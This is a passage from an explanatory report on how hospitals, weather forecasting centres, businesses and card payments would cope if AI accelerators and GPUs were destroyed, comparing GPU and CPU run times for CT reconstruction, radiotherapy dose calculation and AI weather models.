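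Recovery took so long because staff had to find other hardware and rebuild systems on it. If all accelerators were destroyed, staff would have no equivalent hardware to use until factories made more. The files would be safer, however, because the disks would survive.

### Why a full loss would be worse than an AI outage

The AI outages in these studies were short, and users expected the service to come back. The eight outages Cheng and colleagues studied averaged about two hours. During an outage that short, an investor can put off reading a company report until the afternoon, and a programmer can test old code while waiting for help with new code. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected developers, and these averaged 3.6 hours. At least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption for about 14% of the time studied, so frequent users have had plenty of practice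 at waiting or switching.

Users could not switch to another AI provider if every provider lost its accelerators. During the ChatGPT outages of 2023, people could use another chatbot, and Italian programmers still had Copilot. When three big providers failed together on 3 September 2026, Google's Gemini had only a narrower disruption, according to IBTimes Australia. No outage so far has shown what happens when a company's usual provider and all its alternatives are unavailable for months.

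The outages also left the accelerators intact. While ChatGPT was down, researchers could still run simulations on their own GPUs and editors could still use graphics cards, so a study of chatbot failures can't measure the loss of that work.

Past outages may also overstate the harm of a lasting loss, because people caught out by a sudden outage may do worse than they would after a few weeks of adjustment. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better ways of working. New staff wouldn't have this advantage, since they would have to learn the job without the assistant.

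### How much firms and governments use hosted models

Hosted models have spread quickly since the 2023 outages. ChatGPT receives billions of queries a week from hundreds of millions of users, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. By one estimate from early 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was writing about 4% of the commits on GitHub.

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which Jackson cites, almost a quarter of firms were using AI agents at least moderately. All the firms surveyed already used AI, so the share among all businesses must be lower. Only one in five of those surveyed said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A firm without one may not know which tasks its agents have taken over, and would have to find out during the outage.

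Governments are adopting the same tools. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In December 2025 the US Defense Department introduced a chatbot service for about three million staff and contractors.

Such figures show how many users there are, but little about how many have a fallback. Staff in a city office that drafts letters with a chatbot can go back to writing them themselves. A company that has closed its call centre and uses an AI agent for every refund may have to hire and train people before it can issue any more. Most surveys would count both as organisations that use AI.

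## Hospitals

Most hospital equipment doesn't use AI, and the machines that keep patients alive from minute to minute run on microcontrollers and CPUs. Accelerators matter mainly in radiology and radiotherapy. Some hospitals may use AI only to type up doctors' notes, while others use it to help calculate how much radiation a tumour receives.

### Records, monitors and pumps

Patient records are stored in a database on CPU servers, and staff read them on ordinary PCs. Both the servers and the PCs would survive a narrow or middle loss. A wide loss would destroy most of the PCs and many of the newer servers. The records would remain on disk, but staff would have to work from paper charts, as many did during the CrowdStrike failure.

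Bedside monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators do not need AI accelerators. A monitor takes a few hundred readings a second from each sensor, which is very little work for a modern chip. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, needs a microcontroller to turn a motor and check for blockages. In a ventilator, microcontrollers open and close valves in response to the pressure and flow of the patient's breath.

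Many newer ventilators and pumps have a colour touch screen run by a system on a chip, like the washing machine described earlier. After a wide loss, the screen would go dark. Some ventilators might carry on with their last settings, while others would sound an alarm and stop. Staff can keep a patient breathing by squeezing a bag by hand, but this occupies one person per patient. Replacing a pump is easier, because a nurse can hang the drug above the bed, let gravity feed it and count the drops, though this is less precise.

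Laboratory analysers move blood samples, mix them with chemicals and measure the result, often as a change of colour. Microcontrollers run the motors and a PC displays the results. A few instruments photograph blood cells and sort them with a neural network, but a technician with a microscope can do the same job more slowly. Most large analysers would still work after a middle loss but not a wide one, because they can't report results without the PC.

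### How a CT scanner makes a picture

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and measures how much gets through. If *I₀* is the strength of the beam when it leaves the X-ray tube and *I* is its strength at the detector, the computer first calculates

*p = −ln(I/I₀)*.

The value *p* is the total absorption along one line through the body. It doesn't show where on the line the absorption happened, so a bone near the front gives the same reading as one near the back. The computer works out the position by combining lines from different angles.

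To do this, it first sharpens each view with a mathematical filter, because otherwise the finished picture would be blurred. Then, for every pixel, it adds together the readings from each view whose lines passed through that pixel. The second step is called back-projection, and the whole method is called filtered back projection. *Iterative Reconstruction of Micro Computed Tomography Scans Using Multiple Heterogeneous GPUs* describes it as the general method for CT.

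Back-projection takes most of the time in CT reconstruction. A slice usually has 512 × 512 pixels, and a scanner may take 1,000 views in one rotation, so each slice needs about 262 million additions. A scan with 500 slices needs about 131 billion. Each pixel can be calculated independently, so the work suits a GPU.

Suppose, for illustration, that a CPU server can do 5 billion of these additions a second. It would finish the scan in about 26 seconds, which is fast enough even for an emergency department.

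Iterative reconstruction takes far longer. The computer guesses the picture, calculates what the detector would have measured if the guess were right, compares that with the real measurements and corrects the guess. A hundred corrections, each with one pass from picture to measurements and one pass back, would take the same server almost an hour and a half. The advantage of these methods is that they can produce a clear picture from a lower X-ray dose. Manufacturers now sell neural networks that remove noise or help to build the picture, and these also run well on GPUs.

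Larger detectors were another reason to switch to GPUs. At Empa, a Swiss research institute that scans industrial objects, detectors grew from about 512 × 512 pixels to 4,096 × 4,096. According to *Principles for an Implementation of a Complete CT Reconstruction Tool Chain*, the institute moved back-projection to a GPU because it needed a matching increase in speed.

In published tests, GPUs reconstructed images from X-ray scans much faster than CPUs. *GPU-Based 3D Cone-Beam CT Image Reconstruction for Large Data Volume* reports that a GPU did back-projection 110 to 120 times as fast as the CPU in the same PC, with virtually identical image quality. For an iterative method, *Integration of TomoPy and the ASTRA toolbox* reports that eight CPU cores took roughly 600 times as long as GPUs. That test used different software on the CPUs and GPUs, which may explain some of the gap. It also used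 data from a synchrotron, a large X-ray source for research, and neither result was measured on a hospital scanner.

### Whether a scanner could go back to a CPU

Hospitals began using CT in the 1970s, before GPUs existed, and for decades scanners built their pictures on small general-purpose computers and special circuit boards. A CPU can still do the mathematics. *Fast reconstruction of 3D volumes from 2D CT projection data with GPUs* (Leeser, Mukherjee and Brock, 2014) presents versions of the same three-dimensional reconstruction for a CPU alone and for a CPU with a GPU.

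A hospital can't rewrite its scanner's software, however. If the manufacturer wrote the reconstruction software only for a GPU, the scanner could still collect measurements after a middle loss, but it couldn't turn them into an image. The manufacturer would have to write a CPU version, test it and, in many countries, satisfy a regulator. Manufacturers seldom publish which methods can run without a GPU, but most newer CT scanners would probably stop producing images until new software arrived, while some older ones would keep working. Doctors could use plain X-rays for some patients, because an X-ray detector records a flat image directly.

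Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) pictures are easier to compute on a CPU. The scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen atoms in the body give off a faint radio signal. Extra magnetic fields make the signal vary with position, and each measurement fills one row of a table. When the table is full, a calculation called a Fourier transform separates the signals by position to produce the picture.

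A fast Fourier transform of a 256 × 256 table takes about 5 million arithmetic steps. An MRI scan with 30 slices and 16 receiving coils needs 480 of these transforms, or about 2.5 billion steps, which a CPU can do in a few seconds.

Manufacturers added GPUs to MRI scanners mainly to shorten the time patients spend inside. The scanner skips many rows of its table of measurements, and the computer fills in the missing rows with iterative methods or a neural network. A plain Fourier transform of an incomplete table gives a picture in which parts of the body overlap. If a scanner's software can still run the plain Fourier transform on a CPU, staff can measure every row instead. Each scan would take longer, so the hospital would scan fewer patients each day.

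Ultrasound has the tightest deadline. The probe sends sound pulses into the body, and the machine combines the echoes into a moving picture, often at around 30 frames a second, so each frame must be ready in about 33 milliseconds. If a GPU takes 10 milliseconds and a CPU takes 20 times as long, the picture drops to five frames a second, too slow to follow a heart valve. Many older machines do this work on purpose-built chips and would survive a middle loss, but newer ones that do it in software on a GPU would not. Some handheld probes use a phone as their computer, so only a wide loss would stop them.

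Many radiologists read scans on workstations with a graphics card that drives large, high-quality monitors. After a middle loss, the old scans would still be in the archive, but radiologists might have to view them on an office PC.

### Calculating a dose of radiation

Radiotherapy kills tumour cells with radiation while limiting damage to the healthy tissue around them. Staff first take a CT scan and outline the tumour and nearby organs. Planning software then tests many combinations of beam angle, shape and strength, calculates the dose each would deliver, and adjusts them until the plan is good enough.

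The most accurate way to calculate the dose is the Monte Carlo method, which simulates particles one at a time. For each particle, the computer picks a random distance to the next collision, using probabilities that depend on the tissue. It then picks the type of collision, records how much energy the particle leaves there, and follows the particle and any others it knocks loose until they stop or leave the body. Adding up the energy from millions of particles gives the dose at every point.

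Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of particles, so halving the error takes four times as many particles. But the particles don't affect each other, so this work suits a GPU too.

Clinics treated patients with computer-planned radiation long before they had GPUs. According to *Radiation Therapy Dose Calculation using Graphics Processing Units*, a talk from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the first commercial 3D planning systems in the early 1990s took 5 to 30 minutes to calculate the dose from one beam. Faster CPUs later cut this to seconds or minutes. *DeepSMCP* reports that most clinics still use simplified methods that typically take several minutes.

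Around 2020, hospital physicists in Vienna measured the difference between GPU and CPU calculation in Varian's Eclipse, a widely used radiotherapy planning system. Gesundheitsverbund's *Eclipse GPU Calculation* describes how they ran the same head-and-neck plan on a GPU and then on the same workstation's CPUs, switching between the two with a checkbox marked "Use GPU".

*Commissioning and validation of the Elekta One GPUMCD algorithm* (Rusu, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times of a GPU program and an older Monte Carlo program, XVMC, on the same hardware. XVMC dates from around 2000, before planning systems used GPUs. The two programs also simulate particles differently, so the GPU explains only part of the difference in speed.

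| Calculation | GPU program | CPU or older program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-and-neck plan (Gesundheitsverbund) | 73 seconds | 316 seconds | 4.3 |
| Beam 2 cm square (Rusu and colleagues) | 1.3 seconds | 83.9 seconds | 65 |
| Beam 10 cm square (Rusu and colleagues) | 25.1 seconds | 355.7 seconds | 14 |
| Beam 40 cm square (Rusu and colleagues) | 358.1 seconds | 2,568.6 seconds | 7 |

The slower calculations would inconvenience clinics but rarely stop treatment. Twenty dose calculations like the one in Vienna would take 105 minutes instead of 24. Clinics usually prepare a plan days before the first treatment, so most could leave the computer running overnight. They could also accept slightly more random error. Rusu and colleagues timed the single beams at 0.5% uncertainty but made their treatment plans at 1%, which needs about a quarter as many particles. At 1%, the older program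 would take about 90 seconds for the 10 cm beam.

A simpler method can save more time than a GPU. In older CPU-only timings, Gesundheitsverbund reported 227 seconds for a single fixed beam with the accurate method and 11 seconds with a simpler one, which was about 20 times faster.

The loss of accuracy is usually small. Paudel, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental evaluation of a GPU‐based Monte Carlo dose calculation algorithm*, compared calculated doses with measurements in blocks of plastic, cork and artificial bone. For a narrow beam aimed at a simulated tumour inside cork, which stood in for lung, the GPU program was within 2.5% or 2.5 mm of the film measurements, while XVMC and a simpler method were off by up to 4% or 4 mm. With wider beams, all three matched the measurements well. A clinic that lost its GPUs might therefore postpone treating some small lung tumours and plan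 treatment for most other patients as before.

Proton therapy, which uses protons instead of X-rays, takes more computation to plan. *A review and bibliometric analysis of global research on proton radiotherapy* cites an estimate of about 6 hours per patient for a full Monte Carlo calculation. In *Application of dose kernel calculation using a simplified Monte Carlo method*, a simplified version took about 39 minutes for one plan on a four-core CPU, including the search for the best beam settings. For a large tumour, the longest part of the calculation alone would take about 3.4 hours.

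Newer software is much faster. RaySearch, the Swedish company that makes the RayStation planning system, said its GPU program for protons was ten times as fast as its CPU program (AuntMinnie, *RaySearch unveils new RayStation release*, 2019). A later version typically calculates the final dose in under five seconds and uses the same physics as the CPU program, according to Imaging Technology News. If the GPU program is still ten times as fast, the CPU program would take less than a minute.

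### When the arithmetic isn't the problem

RayStation can calculate doses on a CPU, but it still wouldn't keep running after a middle loss. RaySearch's *RayStation 10B System Environment Guidelines* (2020) specifies an Nvidia graphics card even for basic display. Without one, the planner would have no supported way to see the patient's scan with the beams drawn on it. RaySearch might be able to remove this requirement with an update.

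Clinics with Eclipse could turn off its GPU option, but they might also be unable to use their monitors. The Dell workstations in Vienna have server-class processors, which have no built-in GPU to drive a monitor. Staff might be able to log in remotely from an office PC, if the software can display its images over that connection.

Clinics also check each plan with a second, independent program. RadCalc, one such program, has at least one calculation engine that requires an NVIDIA GPU, according to the maker's hardware sheet, RadCalc (2024). Physicists can instead measure the beam with detectors in a plastic block before the patient is treated, but this takes up time on the treatment machine.

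A narrow loss could also disrupt radiotherapy planning. RaySearch describes a set-up in which several planners share a central server with one graphics card for display and another for calculation. NVIDIA's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* promotes running RayStation remotely on such servers. A narrow loss would destroy the server's GPUs if it were in a commercial data centre. If it were in the hospital's own server room, their survival would depend on whether that room counts as a data centre. A clinic with a graphics card in each planner's own computer could keep planning, but one that had moved everything to a shared server might be unable to plan any new treatments.

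### Giving the treatment

Radiotherapy machines are linear accelerators, which speed up electrons and are unrelated to AI accelerators. A finished treatment plan is a list of settings for the machine, such as angles, beam shapes and doses, which ordinary computers and microcontrollers carry out. Treatment often takes many sessions over several weeks, and patients with a finished plan could mostly continue after a middle loss.

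Radiotherapy patients have to lie in the right position for treatment. Many treatment machines take a quick CT scan before each session to check this, and may use a GPU to build the image. Without the GPU, staff can compare two flat X-rays with images from the treatment plan, although soft tissue is hard to see on X-rays.

Radiotherapy that staff replan on the day of treatment would stop, because the patient waits on the table while the computer recalculates the dose. Since 2019, Elekta's Unity, which combines an MRI scanner with a linear accelerator, has used the GPU program that Rusu and colleagues tested. Taking ten minutes instead of one is harmless when the calculation runs overnight, but a patient on the table moves and their bladder fills in that time.

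Surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. Microcontrollers and CPUs can handle the quick, simple calculations that control the motors. The surgeon needs live video from inside the body, and some newer systems may process it on a GPU. If the picture failed during an operation, the surgeon would have to remove the instruments and finish by hand, through small cuts or by opening the patient up. Hospitals that usually do a certain operation by robot may have few surgeons still practised at doing it by hand.

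### AI that advises and AI that treats

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026. They cover about 1,195 different devices, because new versions of a product can have their own entries. The FDA granted 335 of the authorisations in 2025, and about three-quarters of the total are for radiology.

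*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorts the 1,357 entries on the list in January 2026 by what the AI does. Only 104 (7.7%) help to plan, guide or deliver a treatment. Another 780 interpret images or signals, 380 give alerts or risk scores, 78 take measurements and 15 manage workflow.

Some of the other 92% do more than advise a clinician. Rowe and colleagues count AI that helps to build a scanner's picture as interpretation, and losing the picture is much worse than losing a comment on it. Alshahrani found that 399 entries, about a quarter of the longer list, are imaging machines such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners. Excluding these and the treatment devices, roughly two-thirds of the list is software that advises staff or organises their work. The estimate is rough because the two counts are five months apart.

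Many of these devices may not need an accelerator. The oldest entry is from 1995, and a small neural network can run on a CPU. It is also unclear how much patients would lose without the advice. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that researchers had evaluated only three of the devices for results such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital.

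AI triage of scans is a typical example of advice. The software checks each new scan for urgent problems, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a radiologist if it finds signs of one. A narrow loss would stop versions that run on GPUs in the cloud. Radiologists would still read every scan, but in order of arrival or by how urgent the referring doctor thought it was, so an unexpected bleed could wait longer.

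Automatic note-taking would be the most obvious failure if hospitals lost only AI accelerators. The software records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a note for the doctor to correct, usually with hosted AI models. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that the FDA's list is not a full inventory of AI in health care, so its count is little help in measuring how common this software is. Doctors could still type their notes or dictate them to older speech-recognition software that runs on a PC. A clinic that had booked more patients per day because of automatic note-taking would have to see fewer, or its doctors would have to stay late.

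### What each loss would stop

A narrow loss would mainly remove cloud services, but it would also affect radiotherapy planning at hospitals that do it on shared servers. A middle loss would affect imaging and radiotherapy. In radiotherapy, the display and the software requirements would cause more trouble than slower calculations. The table assumes typical equipment, and individual models will differ.

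| Function | Narrow loss | Middle loss | Wide loss | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Work | Work | Most PCs and many newer servers stop | Paper charts |
| Bedside monitors | Work | Mostly work | Many newer models stop | Staff take readings by hand |
| Ventilators | Work | Work | Newer models lose their screens and some stop | Hand-squeezed bag |
| Infusion pumps | Work | Work | Newer models lose their screens and some stop | Gravity drip |
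| Laboratory analysers | Work | Mostly work | Most large ones stop | Manual tests and microscopes |
| CT | Works | Most recent scanners probably stop | Nearly all stop | Older scanners or plain X-rays, while these work |
| MRI | Works | Many recent scanners probably stop | Nearly all stop | Slower scans, if the software can run on a CPU |
| Ultrasound | Works | Newer GPU models stop | Most stop | Older machines |
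| Radiotherapy planning | Works, except on data-centre servers | Slows down or stops, depending on the software | Stops | CPU calculation or simpler dose methods |
| Radiotherapy delivery | Works | Finished plans mostly continue, but same-day replanning stops | Nearly all stops | Flat X-rays for positioning, while these work |
| Surgical robots | Work | Models that need a GPU for video stop | Most stop | Keyhole or open surgery by hand |
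| AI triage of scans | Cloud versions stop | Most versions stop, except those on CPUs | Stops | Radiologists sort the queue themselves |
| Automatic note-taking | Stops | Stops | Stops | Typing or dictation; handwriting after a wide loss |

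## Weather forecasting

If every AI accelerator failed tonight, most countries would still get a weather forecast tomorrow. The large weather centres simulate the atmosphere mainly on CPUs, although several now also run AI models. Switzerland is the clearest exception, because its national weather service runs its main forecasting model on GPUs.

### From measurements to warnings

Weather centres collect measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons, radar and ground stations. The US National Weather Service receives billions of them a day, according to a talk by David Michaud, who manages its supercomputers, automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. At a fixed cutoff time, he said, the service checks the quality of the data and uses them to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. A forecast model starts from that estimate and calculates how the weather will develop.

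The measurements leave large gaps, for example over oceans, and some are wrong. Forecasters fill the gaps with the previous forecast, which already contains an estimate for every place. Combining the two is called data assimilation. For a single temperature, if *f* is the forecast value and *m* is the measurement, the best estimate is

*f + K(m − f)*, where *K = a²/(a² + b²)*.

Here *a* is the typical error of the forecast and *b* is the typical error of the measurement. Suppose the last forecast for a town was 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C with a typical error of 1°C. Then *K* is 0.8 and the estimate is 12.4°C, which is closer to the thermometer reading because that is more reliable. A real system estimates millions of values together, and also uses each reading to correct the estimates for nearby places.

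Knowing how far to trust a forecast is the hard part of forecasting. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, runs an ensemble of 41 slightly different versions of a one-hour forecast and treats the forecast as less certain where their results differ.

When the main forecast is ready, computers turn it into maps, flight data and other products. The US weather service makes 14 million of these a day and counts one as late if it appears more than 15 minutes after its usual time. Staff at 122 local offices use the products to decide on warnings and advise officials whether to close a road or evacuate a town.

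### Physics models and AI models

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over a short time, then repeats the calculation from the new values. *Operational numerical weather prediction with ICON on GPUs (version 2024.10)* (Lapillonne, Hupp and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest-resolution Swiss model, which has about 1.15 million columns of air with 80 boxes in each. It moves forward ten seconds at a time, so a 33-hour forecast takes 11,880 steps and about 1.1 trillion box updates. MeteoSwiss makes 11 such forecasts eight times a day.

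This method has always been useful only when computers could run it fast enough. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began in 1975 with rented time on a computer that would have needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast. Its first Cray supercomputer cut that to five hours (Hawkins 2025, *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF*). Both machines were in use decades before GPUs were used for forecasting.

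An AI weather model learns to forecast from past weather data, with no equations for the atmosphere written into it. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 steps. DeepMind trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017, which ECMWF made by combining old measurements with a physics model.

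AI models still depend on physics models for their starting point. In the US, this is an estimate of the atmosphere produced by the service's physics-based system. Michaud said the service wouldn't switch straight to making AI forecasts directly from observations. The physics forecasts could continue if the GPUs failed, but the US AI forecasts would lack a starting point within hours of losing the physics models.

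### Which chips the centres use

| Centre | Main chips for physics forecasts | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AMD CPUs | 2025 |
| US National Weather Service | AMD CPUs | 2025 |
| UK Met Office | AMD CPUs | 2025 |
| MeteoSwiss | Nvidia GPUs | 2026 |
| German Weather Service | NEC vector processors | 2023 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency | CPUs in Fujitsu machines | 2024 |
| China Meteorological Administration | Intel CPUs | 2018 |

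ECMWF's computers in Bologna include four clusters of 1,920 servers, with two CPUs in each server. Hawkins also lists 62 GPU servers, with 248 GPUs in total. The centre uses GPUs for its AI forecasts, but its physics model still runs on CPUs. The AI forecasts became operational in February 2025, and a second version replaced the first in May 2026.

The US service has two matching supercomputers, in Virginia and Arizona, and can move its whole operation from one to the other in ten minutes. VAST Data's *NOAA AI forecasting shift is changing how scientific infrastructure gets built* describes a separate cluster of H100 GPUs for AI work. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the weather service's parent agency.)

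The German machine is a borderline case. Its vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and NEC sells them on plug-in cards that resemble graphics cards. But they have no circuits designed for graphics or neural networks, so the machine would survive. Jacob, Alexeev and colleagues (2023) reported in *ICON-GPU for Numerical Weather Prediction* that typical forecasts ran faster and used less energy on GPUs, and the German service may have changed its equipment since then.

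The Chinese entry is the least certain. It describes a machine that the Chinese company Sugon supplied in 2018, and the weather service has since introduced several AI models and may have bought other hardware.

### What the AI models add

When ECMWF introduced its AI model, it said the model beat the best physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The average gain is smaller.

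NOAA introduced three AI systems in December 2025. One makes a single forecast, another makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and the third combines those 31 with the 31 from the older physics ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the AI ensemble's forecast skill extends a day further than the physics ensemble's. Its forecast for seven days ahead is therefore about as good as the older system's forecast for six. CBS News gives the gain as 18 to 24 hours.

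Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, a summary from two months before the launch. They called the AI ensemble comparable to the physics ensemble and found the combination better than either. A centre that lost its AI forecasts might therefore lose between very little and a day of useful warning. Physics-based forecasts have improved by about a day per decade, so at worst the loss would undo roughly ten years of progress.

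Forecasts of hurricane tracks would get worse. NOAA's single AI forecast is much better than its physics model at predicting a storm's track five or six days ahead, but somewhat worse at predicting its strength. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) lists strength as something to improve in later versions. Forecasters can already look at both models, so without the AI forecast they would still have the better estimate of strength.

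### Running an AI forecast on a CPU

GPUs make AI forecasts fast. Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted GraphCast to US data and used it to produce a ten-day forecast in two minutes on one Nvidia A100 (*GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*).

Nobody seems to have carefully compared how long the same forecast takes on a GPU and a CPU, but several people have published rough timings. Notes for a University at Albany course give about seven minutes for an 18-hour GraphCast forecast. This was apparently on a CPU, since the notes suggest switching to a GPU to make it "very fast". *Run Your Own AI Weather Model* reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather takes about four minutes per step on a CPU. The table shows these timings scaled to ten-day forecasts, assuming six-hour steps.

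| Model and chip | Reported time | Time for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast on one A100 GPU (Tabas and colleagues) | 2 minutes for 10 days | 2 minutes |
| GraphCast, apparently on a CPU (University at Albany) | About 7 minutes for 18 hours | About 93 minutes |
| Pangu-Weather on a CPU (*Run Your Own AI Weather Model*) | About 4 minutes per step | About 160 minutes |

These run times fit the general guidance in *AI for Numerical Weather Prediction (NWP)* (2024) of several hours on a CPU and around one minute on a modern GPU.

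The US service starts a new global forecast every six hours. Based on the Albany figure, a CPU would take about 47 times as long as the A100 to run the AI forecast but would still finish with more than four hours to spare, so the forecast meets the test for moving work to CPUs. It would take about as long as the US physics model, which runs for an hour and a half on 25,000 CPU cores. Users who were used to getting the AI forecast sooner would have to wait.

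At the slower Pangu-Weather rate, a 15-day forecast would take four hours. ECMWF could run an ensemble of 50 such forecasts at once on 50 servers, less than 1% of the 7,680 in its main clusters. It would first need a version of its own AI model that ran well on CPUs, and that model might be slower than Pangu-Weather.

The US weather service may already run its AI forecasts on CPUs. NOAA says its single 16-day AI forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics model. At the speed Tabas and colleagues measured, an A100 GPU would need little more than three minutes. The physics model uses 25,000 cores for an hour and a half, and 0.3% of that is about 112 core-hours, or roughly 170 cores for 40 minutes. One or two of the service's ordinary CPU servers could supply that. GPU support is also optional in the instructions for *Global EAGLE ensemble*, the experimental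 version of the AI ensemble.

The published figures fit CPUs much better than GPUs, but NOAA hasn't said which chips it uses for its AI forecasts, and Michaud described test runs that took seven minutes on a few H100 GPUs. If the forecasts do run on CPUs, the US would keep them after losing every GPU.

Some forecasts have much tighter deadlines. Redmon (2025) compares two versions of a US system for predicting severe storms over the next few hours. The physics version takes ten minutes on more than 1,000 CPUs, while an experimental AI version takes one minute on a single GPU. Forecasters could go back to the physics version if the weather service had kept the CPUs to run it.

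### Why retraining would stop

Training is much harder to move to CPUs. DeepMind needed about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPUs to train GraphCast. If a CPU server took 50 times as long as a TPU, 32 servers would need almost four years. Adding servers would help less than it does for an ensemble, because each round of training depends on the one before. Tabas and colleagues used 32 H100s just to adjust the finished model to US data.

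A forecasting centre could keep using its existing AI model. GraphCast's main training data end in 2017, and Tabas and colleagues adjusted it with data from before 2023, so a model doesn't become useless when its data are a few years old. Problems would build up gradually as the climate warmed, or appear suddenly if the centre changed the system that supplies the starting conditions. The centre might then have to delay improvements to its physics model to keep the AI model working.

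### What Switzerland could do without GPUs

MeteoSwiss has run its forecasts on GPUs for about ten years and has used its current model, ICON, on them since May 2024. Almost the whole simulation runs on the GPUs, because copying all the data between CPU and GPU takes about as long as calculating a time step. The CPUs start the model, combine the ensemble with the measurements and save the results.

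The 42 servers that produce the forecasts contain 168 GPUs but 42 CPUs. Hupp (2025) lists another 18 servers with two CPUs each, for a total of 78 CPUs. Lapillonne and colleagues found that a GPU runs the model 5.5 times as fast as a CPU, so without GPUs the system would have about a twelfth of its computing power. The backup system in Lugano also relies on GPUs and would fail at the same time.

The software would be less of a problem, because ICON still runs on CPUs, and MeteoSwiss tested it on them until late 2022. In the published timings, eight CPUs took 526 seconds to simulate one hour with the fine model, so they would need nearly five hours for a 33-hour forecast. All 78 CPUs could finish one in about half an hour if they shared the work perfectly. But they would also need 37 minutes of every hour for the 41 short forecasts used in data assimilation, which would leave time for about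 two 33-hour forecasts in the three hours between runs, instead of 11.

MeteoSwiss would do better to drop its 1 km model and rely on the coarser one it also runs. The coarser model's grid boxes are about 2.1 km across, and it needs roughly an eighth as much computation per simulated hour. The CPUs could complete all 21 of its five-day forecasts in just under five hours, and a new set is due every six. That would leave barely enough time for data assimilation on the same grid, and forecasts would reach users hours later than they do now.

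Switzerland would probably lose its own detailed forecasts for some days while staff set this up. Meanwhile, it could use forecasts from ECMWF and from the German service, whose regional model covers Switzerland, but forecasters would have less detail on thunderstorms and on winds in narrow Alpine valleys.

### Which forecasts would stop

A few other forecasts would stop because they run on GPUs. Brown (2025) describes a commercial physics model, optimised for GPUs in Amazon's cloud, that updates worldwide forecasts every hour. East Africa's regional climate centre, ICPAC, runs ECMWF's AI ensemble on GPUs that it rents when needed (ICPAC, *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble Forecasting with GPU Cloud Computing*, 2025). ICPAC could download ECMWF's physics forecasts instead, but it could no longer run its own ensemble.

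ECMWF would lose some accuracy until it moved its AI model to CPUs. The British and Japanese services, and probably the US one, would hardly notice at first. The German service would also keep its main forecasts if it still uses the vector machine. The effect on China's service is harder to judge without newer information about its hardware.

If the destruction extended to processors with a built-in GPU or matrix unit, weather simulations could continue, because the AMD processors in the main US and ECMWF machines have neither. But most forecasters' PCs would stop working, and so would the phones on which people receive warnings. Officials would have to rely on sirens and whichever radios still worked.

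### New machines

The centres' dependence on GPUs could increase considerably in the next few years. ECMWF plans to install its next supercomputer in 2027, and its present contract runs until the end of October that year. Lange, Reuter and colleagues report in *GPU-adaptation of the IFS for EuroHPC machines* that ECMWF has included a GPU version of its physics model in the tests for bidders. Early results show that the GPU version is already competitive with the CPU version, and programmers expect to make it faster.

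That doesn't commit ECMWF to buying GPUs for its physics forecasts. It also produces the CPU and GPU versions of its software from the same code, so the CPU version should remain usable. But if ECMWF replaced most of its CPUs with GPUs, it would be vulnerable in the same way MeteoSwiss is now. Losing the GPUs would leave it with working software but too few processors to run it on. MeteoSwiss would be affected too, because it takes the weather at the edges of its region from ECMWF's global forecasts.

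The US weather service is changing both its chips and the data centers that house them. NOAA announced in August 2026 that it would move its operational forecasting to Google Cloud by December 2027. It could still run its physics models on CPUs there, but it would rent those CPUs from a company that also operates millions of AI accelerators.

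## Finance

If only AI accelerators were destroyed, people could still pay by card and shops would still receive their money, because CPUs and microcontrollers do nearly all the processing for card payments and the bank transfers that follow. Banks would probably catch less fraud, and those that calculate their risks on GPUs would wait longer for the results. Some trading firms would predict prices less accurately, which could raise the cost of trading shares.

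### A card payment from tap to settlement

A bank card contains a microcontroller, which the terminal powers by radio when the customer taps. The microcontroller combines a secret key with the details of the purchase to make a code that works only for that payment. The terminal sends the code, the card number and the amount to the acquirer, the company that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer forwards them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which uses the first digits of the card number to identify the bank that issued the card.

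The bank checks the code on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that stores the secret keys. The bank also checks that the customer has enough money and hasn't reported the card stolen, and estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The answer usually reaches the terminal within a second or two.

No money has moved between the banks at this point. Later, often overnight, the acquirer sends the final amounts to the network, which adds up what each bank owes. This is called clearing. In settlement, the banks pay only the difference between what they owe each other. If Bank A's customers spent £8 million at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent £5 million at shops that use Bank A, then A pays B £3 million, ignoring fees. One CPU core can add up 100 million payments in about a second once they are in memory.

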